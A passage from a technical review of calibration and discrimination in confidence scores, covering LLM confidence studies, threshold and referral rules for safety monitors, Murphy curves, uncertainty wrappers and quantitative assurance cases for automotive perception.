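Another test uses questions that take two steps, such as finding the director of a film and then that person's birthplace. If the prompt supplies the answer to the first step, the question becomes easier, so confidence should not fall. When confidence was measured by agreement among answers, it fell in 31 percent of cases. When the model stated its confidence as a number, it fell far less often, but only because nearly every stated confidence was already close to 1. Passing this coherence test therefore does not show that a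 confidence measure is useful.

Matta and colleagues say that widely used confidence measures look well calibrated while breaking the rules of probability. Their main results don't really show this, since calibration errors of 0.700 and 0.778 are very poor and even 0.251 is not good. Smaller tests on 200 questions each provide better evidence that calibration and discrimination don't always go together. When confidence was measured by agreement among answers, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3-14B had the same AUROC, 0.737, but calibration errors of 0.507 and 0.207. Llama 3 8B had a fairly low calibration error of 0.271, but its AUROC was only 0.558.

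Llama 3.2 3B, one of the models tested, is a real example of the constant forecaster. It apparently got none of its sampled questions right and stated a confidence of 0 every time, which gave it a calibration error of 0.000. It has no AUROC because there were no right answers to compare with the wrong ones.

All of these AUROCs come from a single dataset, but they pool easy and hard questions, and agreement among answers is naturally higher on the easy ones.

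### Confidence under rewording

Rewording a prompt can change a model's confidence without changing its answer. In one example from Xia and colleagues, GPT-4o correctly named the frog in an old children's television series, but its stated confidence ranged from 0.05 to 0.95 depending on how the prompt asked for it.

Beyond the simulation described earlier, Xia and colleagues tested nine language models on four sets of factual questions, with 1,000 test questions from each. They reworded the instructions in up to ten ways and calculated the standard deviation of the confidence in each answer. These are the averages over the nine models, with a random number between 0 and 1 as the baseline:

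| Source of the confidence | ECE | AUROC | Standard deviation under rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random number | 0.262 | 0.489 | 0.272 |
| Token probabilities | 0.280 | 0.729 | 0.084 |
| Token probabilities after Platt scaling | 0.162 | 0.766 | 0.016 |
| Number stated by the model | 0.384 | 0.629 | 0.096 |
| Probability of "True" when the model checks its answer | 0.256 | 0.774 | 0.061 |
| Separately trained classifier | 0.117 | 0.754 | 0.013 |

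The random number has a lower ECE than both the token probabilities and the stated confidence because its average, 0.5, happens to be closer to these models' accuracy than their usual high confidences are. Anyone who chose a source by ECE alone would pick the random number, even though it contains no information about which answers are wrong.

The probability of "True" has the best AUROC, but its ECE is barely better than the random number's. The separately trained classifier has less than half that ECE and a slightly lower AUROC. The rankings on the two measures partly agree, since the stated number does badly on both and the trained classifier does well on both.

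Xia and colleagues pooled the four sets of questions, so differences in difficulty between the sets could account for part of every AUROC except the random number's. The rise from 0.729 to 0.766 after Platt scaling is especially suspect, because Platt scaling adjusts the probabilities with two fitted numbers and normally preserves their order, which should leave AUROC unchanged. The scaling may have started from a different version of the token probabilities. If they fitted it separately to each set of questions, pooling alone could also have produced the gain.

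Xia and colleagues also wanted confidence to change when the meaning of the answer changes. On their measure, Platt scaling did worse than random numbers. But the measure depends on the size of the change, and Platt scaling squeezes confidences into a narrow band, which shrinks any change in confidence caused by new wording or a new answer. In the frog example, it turned token probabilities between 0.80 and 1.00 into values between 0.64 and 0.68.

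### Confidence and the decision to answer

Stated confidence may discriminate well, but on something other than whether the answer is correct. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested this at Google DeepMind in a two-stage experiment. A model first answered a question and stated its confidence, without knowing there would be a second stage. It then saw its answer again and chose between giving it to a user and saying "I don't know".

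One can then calculate two AUROCs from the same confidences. The first measures how well the confidences separate right answers from wrong ones, and the second how well they separate answers the model later gave from those it withheld. The second AUROC was higher by 0.16 on average across eight models, four benchmarks, two ways of stating confidence and two versions of the second prompt. For the four models that wrote out their reasoning before answering, it was higher in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark.

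For the four models that did not write out their reasoning, Kumaran could compare stated confidence with the probability of the chosen answer's token. Token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80, compared with 0.51 to 0.68 for stated confidence. Token probabilities predicted the later decision about as well as they predicted correctness.

A model's stated confidence could predict its decision to answer better than it predicts correctness, even if the confidence contained only evidence about correctness. Suppose the confidence is a noisy estimate of correctness, and the model withholds an answer whenever this estimate is low. The confidence would then predict the decision almost perfectly but correctness only roughly.

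To answer this, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could predict. The remainder had a median AUROC of 0.64 for predicting whether the model would withhold its answer, but only 0.49 for correctness. The part of the token probabilities that stated confidence could not predict had a median AUROC of 0.63 for the decision to withhold and 0.69 for correctness. This is good evidence that stated confidence contains something related to the decision but not to correctness. The inference assumes that token probabilities are a good measure of the evidence for an answer, which is less plausible for models that reason at length. For those models, stated confidence predicted correctness better than token probabilities did in four of the seven cases where Kumaran could compare them.

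The internal activity of Gemma 4 31B supports the same conclusion. A simple classifier predicted the model's later decision with an AUROC of about 0.94, using activity from right after the model had answered and before it saw the second prompt. A similar classifier for whether the answer was correct reached only 0.66. Kumaran also shifted the activity along a direction associated with stated confidence, which changed how often the model withheld answers.

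Pooling different benchmarks can't account for the gap, because Kumaran calculated both AUROCs separately for each model and benchmark. The main conclusion also held after controlling for the difficulty of individual questions. The experiment did not measure ECE, and recalibrating the stated confidences with an increasing function would not have changed the AUROCs. A developer could therefore calibrate the confidences perfectly and still have a score that reflects the model's willingness to answer more than its accuracy.

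*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports a similar pattern in four models. Stated confidence separated right from wrong answers less well than recalibrated token probabilities did, but it added information about when the models would decline to answer.

### When to stop training

Developers often stop training a neural network when its loss on a separate validation set is lowest. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) splits this loss into a calibration error and a refinement error, the part that recalibration cannot remove. The two errors typically reach their lowest values at different times during training.

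One possible reason is that the network eventually separates its training examples almost perfectly. To stay calibrated on those examples, it then has to make extremely confident predictions, which are too confident for new ones. Discrimination on new examples may still be improving by then. Stopping at the lowest total loss gives a compromise between calibration error and refinement error. The paper instead proposes choosing the stage with the lowest refinement error on the validation set and recalibrating afterwards.

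The invented component shows why this can help. Suppose an early version has the half-blurred score from before, with a REL of 0, a RES of 0.0128 and so a Brier score of 0.0772. A later version has score C, with a Brier score of 0.0921. Stopping at the lowest Brier score would keep the early version, even though the later one has twice the resolution and recalibration would turn it into score B, with a Brier score of 0.0644.

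This approach assumes that recalibration does not harm discrimination, but Manokhin's results with the Venn–Abers method suggest that recalibration harms it slightly. Venn–Abers uses isotonic regression and has guarantees that hold for any distribution of the data.

| Classifier | Change in absolute Z | Change in logarithmic score | Change in AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | −85.6% | −12.6% | −0.6% |
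| LightGBM | −77.2% | −6.5% | −0.7% |
| CatBoost | −32.4% | +2.1% | −0.6% |

Recalibrating XGBoost seems worthwhile, since it greatly improved calibration and lowered AUROC by only 0.6 percent. CatBoost was already fairly well calibrated, and recalibration made its logarithmic score worse. For each of the three, AUROC improved in at most about a quarter of the 150 tests.

### Post-training and reasoning

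After a language model has learned to predict text, developers train it further to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer, a stage called *post-training*. Matta and colleagues mention OpenAI's finding that post-training made GPT-4 less well calibrated. But Tao and colleagues compared versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 models before and after post-training, and report that it improved both ECE and AUROC for all three sources of confidence.

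Their detailed results only partly support this. These are the averages over the six model sizes with both versions:

| Source of the confidence | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.356 | 0.410 | 0.571 | 0.641 |
| Stated number | 0.445 | 0.397 | 0.601 | 0.658 |
| Hedging language | 0.307 | 0.302 | 0.742 | 0.748 |

ECE and AUROC both improved at every size with stated numbers. With token probabilities, ECE got worse at every size, so the older finding about GPT-4 seems to hold for the token probabilities of these models too, but AUROC improved at five of the six sizes.

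Qwen3 models can also write out their reasoning before they answer. Tao and colleagues say this mode improves confidence estimates without needing higher accuracy. Across the eight sizes tested in both modes, reasoning lowered the average ECE of the models' stated numerical confidence from 0.350 to 0.166. But average accuracy also rose, from 56 to 77 percent. The sum of accuracy and ECE barely changed, so the models seem to have been about as confident as before and right much more often. Discrimination also improved modestly, with average AUROC rising from 0.671 to 0.726.

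Matta and colleagues compared a Llama model with 70 billion parameters to a version trained further on human feedback, and found that calibration improved while discrimination got worse. With agreement among answers as the measure of confidence, calibration error fell from 0.365 to 0.325 and AUROC fell from 0.591 to 0.498. They conclude that the training reduced the model's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. This may be true, but the comparison used only 200 questions, and an AUROC from so few can easily be off by 0.05 by chance.

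### Training people

A November 2026 experiment found that people can also improve their calibration with little improvement in discrimination. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration*, 300 novices judged the probability that an image of a white blood cell showed a blast, an immature cell that can be a sign of cancer. They practised with the predictions of an image classifier that was right 94 percent of the time, then took a test without it. One group saw the classifier's original probabilities, which were underconfident given its accuracy, another saw recalibrated probabilities, and a third saw only the predicted labels.

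The first group's calibration improved, with average REL falling from 0.063 to 0.043, while the other groups' REL hardly changed. The first group's average RES rose from 0.058 to 0.068, but this gain was not clearly larger than the other groups'. Half of the cells were blasts, so UNC was 0.25. Before members of the first group saw the classifier's predictions, their average REL was higher than their average RES, so the average member would have scored slightly better by answering 50 percent every time.

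People seem to have learned from the cautious probabilities to make fewer extreme judgments. At the start, almost half the judgments were at most 0.1 or at least 0.9. In the first group, this share fell below 40 percent. Every image came from the same task, so differences between tasks cannot explain the resolution.

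## Which property a safety argument needs

A developer who wants to show that a component is safe enough might use its predicted error probabilities in an argument with three premises:

1. The component errs at a known rate.
2. The score flags most of the errors.
3. A fallback, such as a human or a simpler program, handles the flagged outputs safely.

The conclusion of the safety argument is that unflagged wrong outputs are rarer than some target. If the base rate of wrong outputs is $\pi$ and the flag's hit rate is $h$, unflagged wrong outputs make up a share $\pi(1-h)$ of all outputs. Flagging the 2,000 outputs that are riskier by score B makes this share 0.10 × 0.16, or 0.016.

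Neither calibration nor AUROC appears in that formula. The first premise needs a base rate, which somebody has to measure by checking outputs. The second needs the hit rate at the threshold the system will use, which is one point on the ROC curve. The third is about the fallback. If the fallback gets 5 percent of the flagged outputs wrong, that adds 0.01 under score B and raises the total to 0.026.

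*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) has names for these quantities. The *residual hazard* is the hazard that remains despite the monitor (0.016 here, if the fallback makes no mistakes), and the *safety gain* is the hazard the monitor removes (0.084). They add up to the hazard of the component on its own. The paper also defines an *availability cost*, which measures how much less useful the system becomes when the monitor rejects good outputs. Score B, for example, sends 1,160 right outputs to the fallback.

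A monitor that flags unusual inputs does not necessarily flag errors, because a model can be right about an unfamiliar image and wrong about a familiar one. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026), which considers runway detection for landing aircraft, separates monitors of the operating conditions, monitors that reject inputs unlike the training data, and monitors that look for inputs on which the model fails. The hit rate in the second premise therefore has to be measured on the model's actual errors.

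Calibration matters when the developer wants the stated probabilities themselves to guarantee the result.

### Accepting outputs up to a threshold

Under the *threshold rule*, the system accepts an output only if its predicted error probability is at most $t$, and sends everything else to the fallback. If the score is calibrated, the error rate among the accepted outputs equals their average stated value, which cannot exceed $t$:

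$$E[Y\mid S\le t]=E[S\mid S\le t]\le t.$$

Here is what the rule accepts at four thresholds, with the share of wrong outputs among those accepted:

| $t$ | Score A | Score B | Score C | Score D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | none | none | 8,000 (2% wrong) | none |
| 0.02 | none | 8,000 (2% wrong) | 8,000 (2% wrong) | none |
| 0.05 | none | 8,000 (2% wrong) | 10,000 (10% wrong) | none |
| 0.10 | 10,000 (10% wrong) | 8,000 (2% wrong) | 10,000 (10% wrong) | 9,600 (6.7% wrong) |

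Scores A, B and D are calibrated, so they never break the bound. Score C breaks it at 0.01 and at 0.05, where it accepts everything and the error rate is twice the bound. At 0.02 and 0.10 it meets the bound only by luck.

But calibration doesn't determine how many outputs the rule accepts. At $t=0.02$, the rule sends every output to the fallback with score A, which is safe but useless, and accepts 80 percent of outputs with score B. The difference is that B has resolution, but a higher RES doesn't always mean that more outputs are accepted. D has slightly more resolution than B, yet the rule accepts nothing with it, because D's resolution comes from picking out a few very risky outputs. To accept many outputs, the rule needs a score that identifies a large group with an error rate of at most $t$. Even then, it can't accept more than about 9,184 outputs with any calibrated score, because only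 9,000 outputs are right and at least 98 percent of those accepted must be right.

*Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* (Groß, Adler and colleagues, 2022) describes a system component that applies this rule, called an *uncertainty supervisor*. In the paper's example, one car follows another closely. The safe distance depends on how hard the leading car can brake, which depends on the grip of its tyres. A machine-learning model estimates that grip, and the dangerous mistake is to estimate it too low. If the probability of that mistake is above a fixed limit, the supervisor replaces the estimate with the highest grip that could occur, so the following car keeps a longer distance. This fallback is safe whatever the true grip is. In another version, the limit depends on the situation, since a collision at very low speed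 does less harm.

### One-sided calibration

The threshold rule needs less than full calibration. Its bound holds if, at every stated error probability up to $t$, the observed error rate is no higher than the stated one, so overstating error probabilities cannot break it.

Doubling both of B's values, to 0.04 and 0.84, shows how different this is from a low calibration error. The new score has an ECE of 0.10 and a REL of 0.0356, both worse than score C's. Yet at $t=0.05$ it accepts the same 8,000 outputs as B, of which 2 percent are wrong, while C accepts everything. Overstating the probabilities does harm at lower thresholds, such as $t=0.02$, where the doubled score accepts nothing.

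So a developer who reports only ECE or REL has left out the direction of the error, which is the part that matters for the bound. Researchers at the Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering in Germany therefore count *overconfidence* separately. It is the part of REL that comes from groups whose stated value is below the observed error rate:

$$\text{Overconfidence}=\sum_{k:\,p_k<r_k}\frac{n_k}{n}(r_k-p_k)^2.$$

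Overconfidence accounts for all of score C's REL of 0.0277 and is 0 for the doubled version of B. It makes up only 0.032 of score E's REL of 0.16, but that fifth is the dangerous part, because at $t=0.02$ E accepts 2,000 outputs and 42 percent of them are wrong. Overconfidence is still an average over all stated values, so it can include mistakes that don't affect any accepted output, as with C's riskier group at $t=0.02$.

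### Referring a fixed share

A fallback often has limited capacity. Under the *referral rule*, the system sends a fixed share of outputs to the fallback, starting with the highest predicted error probabilities, and breaks ties at random. These are the wrong outputs that it accepts, as a share of all outputs:

| Score | AUROC | 4% referred | 20% referred |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 9.6% | 8.0% |
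| B and C | 0.856 | 8.3% | 1.6% |
| D | 0.678 | 6.4% | 5.3% |
| E | 0.144 | 9.9% | 9.6% |

Only the ranking matters here, so scores B and C give identical results even though C is badly calibrated. Referring outputs by score A is equivalent to referring them at random, and using E is worse than random.

D flags a small group of outputs, 90 percent of which are wrong. Despite its much lower AUROC, it beats B when the system refers 4 percent of outputs, and it stays ahead until that share reaches about 9.4 percent. AUROC is the average hit rate over all false alarm rates from 0 to 1, equally weighted. At a referral share of 4 percent, the false alarm rate is only about 0.026 with B and 0.004 with D, so nearly all of the area under either curve comes from thresholds that this system will never use.

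A high AUROC doesn't guarantee that a system catches any errors at the chosen threshold. Suppose a score ranks 1,160 correct outputs highest, followed by all 1,000 incorrect ones and then the remaining correct ones. Its AUROC is 0.871, higher than B's. If the system refers the top 10 percent, it catches no errors with this score and 420 with B. The example is contrived, and recalibration would reveal the odd ordering, but it shows why a safety argument should include the hit rate at the threshold the system uses.

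Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, use the same distinction to match measures to decisions. If each output gets its own decision and the threshold is known, they recommend net benefit, which weighs caught errors against false alarms at that threshold. If the threshold is uncertain, they recommend the Brier or logarithmic score. If the number of referrals is fixed, they recommend the precision or hit rate among the outputs referred, and if that number is unknown, AUROC. However, when they used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three conferences in 2024, they found that accuracy was the most common measure at two of them, followed by AUROC. Accuracy treats a missed error and a false alarm as equally bad, which is seldom right for a safety function.

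### What happens when the inputs get harder

The referral rule doesn't guarantee any particular error rate, although it may seem to avoid the need for calibrated numbers. Suppose half of the component's outputs now fall into B's riskier group, up from a fifth, while the error rates in the two groups stay at 2 and 42 percent.

| Rule, with score B | Outputs referred | Wrong and accepted, before | Wrong and accepted, after |
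|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 0.02 | 2,000, then 5,000 | 1.6% of all outputs | 1.0% of all outputs |
| Referral of 20% | 2,000, then 2,000 | 1.6% of all outputs | 13.6% of all outputs |

The threshold rule keeps the error rate among accepted outputs at 2 percent but more than doubles the fallback's work. The referral rule leaves the work unchanged but lets 3,000 risky outputs through. A team that uses the referral rule therefore has to keep measuring the error rate among accepted outputs, even if the ranking has not got worse.

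The team could get that rate from a calibrated score without new checks. B's values for the 8,000 accepted outputs add up to 160, which is the number of errors among them. C's add up to 8. But the team must still check some outputs to know whether its score is calibrated.

### Murphy curves

Somebody who wants to compare scores before settling on a threshold can look at the loss for each possible one. Dimitriadis and colleagues do this with the *elementary score*. For a threshold θ, an output with predicted error probability $p$ has the penalty

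$$
S_\theta(p,y)=
\begin{cases}
2\theta & \text{if } p>\theta \text{ and the output is right},\\
2(1-\theta) & \text{if } p<\theta \text{ and the output is wrong},\\
2\theta(1-\theta) & \text{if } p=\theta,\\
0 & \text{otherwise}.
\end{cases}
$$

The penalty for a false alarm is thus θ/(1 − θ) times the penalty for a missed error. At θ = 0.02, one missed error carries the same penalty as 49 false alarms. The Murphy curve, mentioned earlier with crossing ROC curves, plots the average penalty against θ. Its height at θ = 0.5 is the misclassification rate, and the area under it is the Brier score.

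For score B between 0.02 and 0.42, there are 1,160 false alarms and 160 missed errors, so the height is 2 × (0.116θ + 0.016(1 − θ)), or 0.032 + 0.2θ. The four scores compare as follows:

| θ | Score A | Score B | Score C | Score D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.034 | 0.018 |
| 0.04 | 0.072 | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.072 |
| 0.20 | 0.160 | 0.072 | 0.160 | 0.104 |
| 0.50 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.068 |
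| Area (Brier score) | 0.0900 | 0.0644 | 0.0921 | 0.0633 |

D has the best Brier score only because it does well at high thresholds. If missed errors are serious, the relevant thresholds are low, and the Brier score gives them very little weight. Thresholds up to 0.05 contribute only 2.4 percent of B's Brier score but 17 percent of its logarithmic score, which is also an average over thresholds but gives much more weight to those near 0 and 1.

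Every proper scoring rule is a weighted average of elementary scores, so a forecaster whose Murphy curve is never above another's does at least as well under every proper rule. Among the solar-flare forecasts, the American ones dominate the Korean ones in this way. The Korean forecasts have a better Brier score than Trinity College Dublin's, but Dublin's have the lower loss at thresholds up to about 0.30, and the Korean ones have the lower loss above 0.50. Somebody who wants a warning even when a flare is fairly unlikely should therefore prefer Dublin's forecasts, even though they are miscalibrated.

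Flores and colleagues propose averaging the loss only over a plausible range of thresholds. They move every stated probability outside the range to its nearest end, compute the Brier score, and subtract the score that perfect predictions would get after the same adjustment. Dividing the difference by the width of the range gives the average height of the Murphy curve there, up to a factor that depends on how one scales the costs. Between 0.01 and 0.05, the average height is 0.036 for B, 0.038 for C and 0.054 for both A and D, so C is a close second in this range even though it has the worst full Brier score of the four.

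They tried this on predictions of breast cancer risk. Doctors disagree about how high a woman's risk should be before they recommend a preventive drug, but the suggested thresholds lie between 1.66 and 3 percent. One model, trained with a threshold of 2 percent in mind, had a much worse Brier score than the others (0.0415 against 0.0263), but its loss within that range was 18 percent lower.

A low Murphy curve does not prove that a component meets a safety target. The curve combines missed errors and false alarms into one score at each threshold, while a safety target limits missed errors regardless of the number of false alarms.

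### A numerical target in an assurance case

An *assurance case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its purpose. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) proposes one with two branches. The first is an argument that the developers have reduced the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. The second is an argument that the probability of a dangerous failure is below a given threshold.

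Their example is a component that looks for stop signs in camera images. A dangerous failure happens when the component misses a stop sign without warning that it may be wrong. The developers want 99.99 percent confidence that the probability of such a failure is at most 0.002. If testing were the only evidence, they would need to find fewer than 149 missed signs in 100,000 images of stop signs. That limit is a rate of about 0.0015, which is below 0.002 because the confidence requirement leaves a margin for chance.

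The full argument adds two things. The car may leave the conditions that the test images represent, for instance by crossing into France. Nobody can test all such situations, so Kläs and colleagues assume that the component always fails in them. On the other side, a runtime monitor catches some of the failures that occur under the intended conditions. The resulting bound is

$$p_{\text{unsafe}}\le p_{\text{test}}\,(1-p_{\text{out}}-p_{\text{detect}})+p_{\text{out}},$$

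where $p_{\text{test}}$ is an upper bound on the failure rate from testing, $p_{\text{out}}$ is the probability of use outside the intended conditions, and $p_{\text{detect}}$ is a lower bound on the share of failures that the monitor catches. (Strictly, the bracket should be $(1-p_{\text{out}})(1-p_{\text{detect}})$, but the difference is less than one in a million here.)

They estimate $p_{\text{out}}$ as 0.0005. For the monitor, they suppose that it catches 85 of about 200 failures. That is 42.5 percent, but with so few failures the lower bound at 99.99 percent confidence is only 0.30. Solving for $p_{\text{test}}$ shows what each step does to the testing requirement:

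| What the argument includes | Highest $p_{\text{test}}$ | If 0.1% of test labels may be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Testing alone | 0.0020 | 0.0010 |
| Also use outside the intended conditions | 0.0015 | 0.0005 |
| Also the runtime monitor | 0.0021 | 0.0011 |
| Also a GPS check for leaving Germany | 0.0025 | 0.0015 |

The last column shows the worst case, in which every wrong label hides a failure. For testing alone, the limit then falls from 149 missed signs to 64, so a small amount of careless labelling more than cancels the monitor's benefit.

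The argument uses only one property of the monitor, $p_{\text{detect}}$, which is its hit rate at a fixed threshold. The bound would not change if the developers replaced the monitor's scores with any others in the same order and moved the threshold to match. The bound also does not depend on the false alarm rate. A monitor that warned about nearly every image would have a high $p_{\text{detect}}$ but leave the car unable to drive, so the developers have to limit false alarms separately.

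The monitor's hit rate is harder to establish for a good component, because the component produces few failures to test the monitor on. If 20 of 200 outputs from the invented component are wrong and a score flags all 20, the lower bound on the score's hit rate is 0.86 at 95 percent confidence and 0.63 at 99.99 percent. Even if the base rate of 0.10 is certain, the developer can claim at 99.99 percent confidence only that less than 3.7 percent of outputs are both wrong and unflagged.

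For the same reason, Kläs and colleagues doubt that advanced detectors of unfamiliar inputs belong in a numerical argument. There is no representative sample of everything outside the intended conditions, so nobody can estimate what share of those inputs a detector catches. They still recommend using these detectors as a last line of defence, but not relying on them. The GPS check is different because one can estimate how often cars leave the country.

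### Uncertainty wrappers

Where the threshold rule needs a stated probability that is rarely too low, the same institute has a method for producing one. Kläs and Sembach (2019), in *Uncertainty Wrappers for Data-Driven Models*, introduced a program that sits outside the model and estimates how likely each output is to be wrong. It works in four steps:

1. Experts list conditions that could affect the model, such as rain, darkness or the distance to an object.
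2. A decision tree splits the training cases by these conditions into groups with similar error rates.
3. Fresh data give the error rate in each group. The wrapper states an upper confidence limit for that rate instead of the rate itself.
4. A separate check estimates whether the system is still operating under its intended conditions.

The third step builds in the one-sided calibration described above. A wrapper is also easy to inspect, because an expert can read from the tree which group each number belongs to.

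The tree has sharp edges, however. A pedestrian at 14.9 metres and one at 15.1 metres may fall into different groups and have very different stated probabilities. Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs (2022), in *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates*, tried five smoother methods. They simulated a car driving through a town in varied weather, ran a standard object detector on the images, and recorded whether it found the pedestrians. About 400,000 images served to evaluate the estimates. UNC was 0.2028 throughout. *Unspecificity* is their name for UNC − RES, the quantity that Sanders called resolution, and lower is better. These are the results for the original tree and three of the alternatives:

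| Method | Brier score | Unspecificity | REL | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.1218 | 0.1211 | 0.0007 | 0.0000007 |
| Random forest (average of many trees) | 0.1191 | 0.0065 | 0.1126 | 0.0592 |
| Fuzzy decision tree | 0.1357 | 0.0125 | 0.1232 | 0.0762 |
| Soft decision tree | 0.1624 | 0.00001 | 0.1624 | 0.1066 |

The random forest has a slightly better Brier score than the tree, but Gerber and colleagues consider it less attractive in many cases because it is much more overconfident. They conclude that smoothing improves resolution and harms calibration.

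The numbers look more like an effect of the grouping. An unspecificity of almost 0 would mean that the soft tree separates right from wrong detections perfectly, which does not fit with its Brier score, the worst in the table. A value that low is consistent with a method that gives nearly every image its own value, the worst case described earlier, in which REL equals the whole Brier score. Overconfidence has the same problem. If each output under score A were its own group, overconfidence would be 0.081, although A is perfectly calibrated. The decision tree's tiny overconfidence is credible because a tree puts many images into each group. Whether the random forest is really overconfident remains open until somebody bins its values or recalibrates them.

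A second study gives better evidence that overconfidence should have its own column. In *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023) studied a car that photographs a traffic sign ten times as it approaches. Taking a majority vote over the images so far lowered the error rate from 7.9 to 5.6 percent. They asked what error probability to state for the vote, given a stated probability for each image.

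| Stated probability for the vote | Brier score | REL | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of the single probabilities | 0.0490 | 0.0057 | 0.0056 |
| Lowest single probability | 0.0481 | 0.0015 | 0.0002 |
| Highest single probability | 0.0588 | 0.0100 | 0.0000005 |
| New decision tree with information about the series | 0.0356 | 0.0010 | 0 |

The product would be correct if errors on successive images were independent. Three images with an error probability of 0.1 each would then give 0.001. But fog or a dirty lens that spoils one image usually spoils the next, so the product is far too low. Taking the highest probability has the worst Brier score and nearly twice the product's REL. But almost all of its miscalibration comes from overestimating the error probability, which is safe, while almost all of the product's comes from underestimating it, which is dangerous. The highest probability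 is therefore the better choice for the threshold rule, despite its worse calibration. Groß and colleagues also warn against judging such estimates by the Brier score alone.

The new tree was best on every measure, so this case required no trade-off between caution and usefulness. It assigned an error probability of 0.0072, at 99.9 percent confidence, to 65.9 percent of cases. Under the threshold rule, a system with $t=0.0072$ could accept about two thirds of its outputs. The lowest error probability from the earlier wrapper, which considered single images, was more than twice as high and applied to only about half as many cases.

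Some safety-relevant uses need calibration but hardly any discrimination. *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) applies wrappers to models that sort the cells of a blood sample by type. Doctors use the proportions of the types to diagnose immune disorders. The sum of the error probabilities of all cells not labelled as lymphocytes, a kind of white blood cell, estimates how many lymphocytes the model may have missed, and so gives an upper limit for their number. This sum doesn't depend on which cells are the doubtful ones. Giving every cell the overall error rate, as score A does, could therefore work if that rate held in each patient's sample.

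### Calibrated on average, wrong in fog

That last condition matters because the threshold rule bounds the error rate across all accepted outputs together, and the rate can be much higher under one operating condition. Suppose that 200 of the 8,000 outputs that score B accepts come from foggy scenes and that 60 of them are wrong, while the other 7,800 contain 100 errors. The overall error rate is 2 percent, which meets the bound, but the rate in fog is 30 percent, and a vehicle that spends the whole morning in fog faces that higher rate throughout. This is the grouping loss described earlier, caused here by a known condition.

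Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, show how strongly a real component's performance can depend on conditions. They trained an object detector on a large collection of driving scenes, then counted how many of the people in 10,000 other images it detected.

| Condition | Found | Missed | Estimated share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conditions together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 |
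| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.250 |

The estimates add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each condition, so 5 out of 22 becomes 6 out of 24, or 0.250. If the detector found 65.3 percent of people in fog, and each detection were independent, it would find 5 or fewer of the 22 less than once in 10,000 tries. Several of the 22 people may have been in the same image, which would make the evidence weaker, but it is still strong enough to show that the overall figure shouldn't be trusted in fog.

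CUBICS measures how often the detector fails, so it directly concerns the first premise of the safety argument. It also bears on calibration. A forecaster who predicted the overall miss rate of 0.347 for every person would be perfectly calibrated over the whole collection but would understate the miss rate in fog by more than half.

CUBICS keeps a separate estimate for each combination of conditions, along with a measure of how little evidence supports it. It then averages these estimates, weighted by how often each combination occurs. The result for people is again 0.653, but with about 21 times the stated uncertainty of the simple pooled figure. If the system is unsure about the conditions, CUBICS divides the observation between the possibilities. For example, if the probability that it was raining is 0.8, a failure counts as 0.8 of a failure in rain and 0.2 of one in dry weather.

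Dividing the data by condition means more data is needed, because each condition needs its own evidence. To show with 99.99 percent confidence that at most 2 percent of outputs are wrong in fog, a developer needs at least 456 checked outputs from foggy scenes with no errors. At 95 percent confidence, the number is 149. CUBICS had 22 people in fog at dawn or dusk and one truck in fog at night, which the detector missed.

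The developer must also label the conditions correctly. Herd and colleagues deliberately moved some clear-day results into the fog group, as a faulty weather sensor might. The fog group had so little data that even a small number of misplaced results made the detector look noticeably better in fog than it was.
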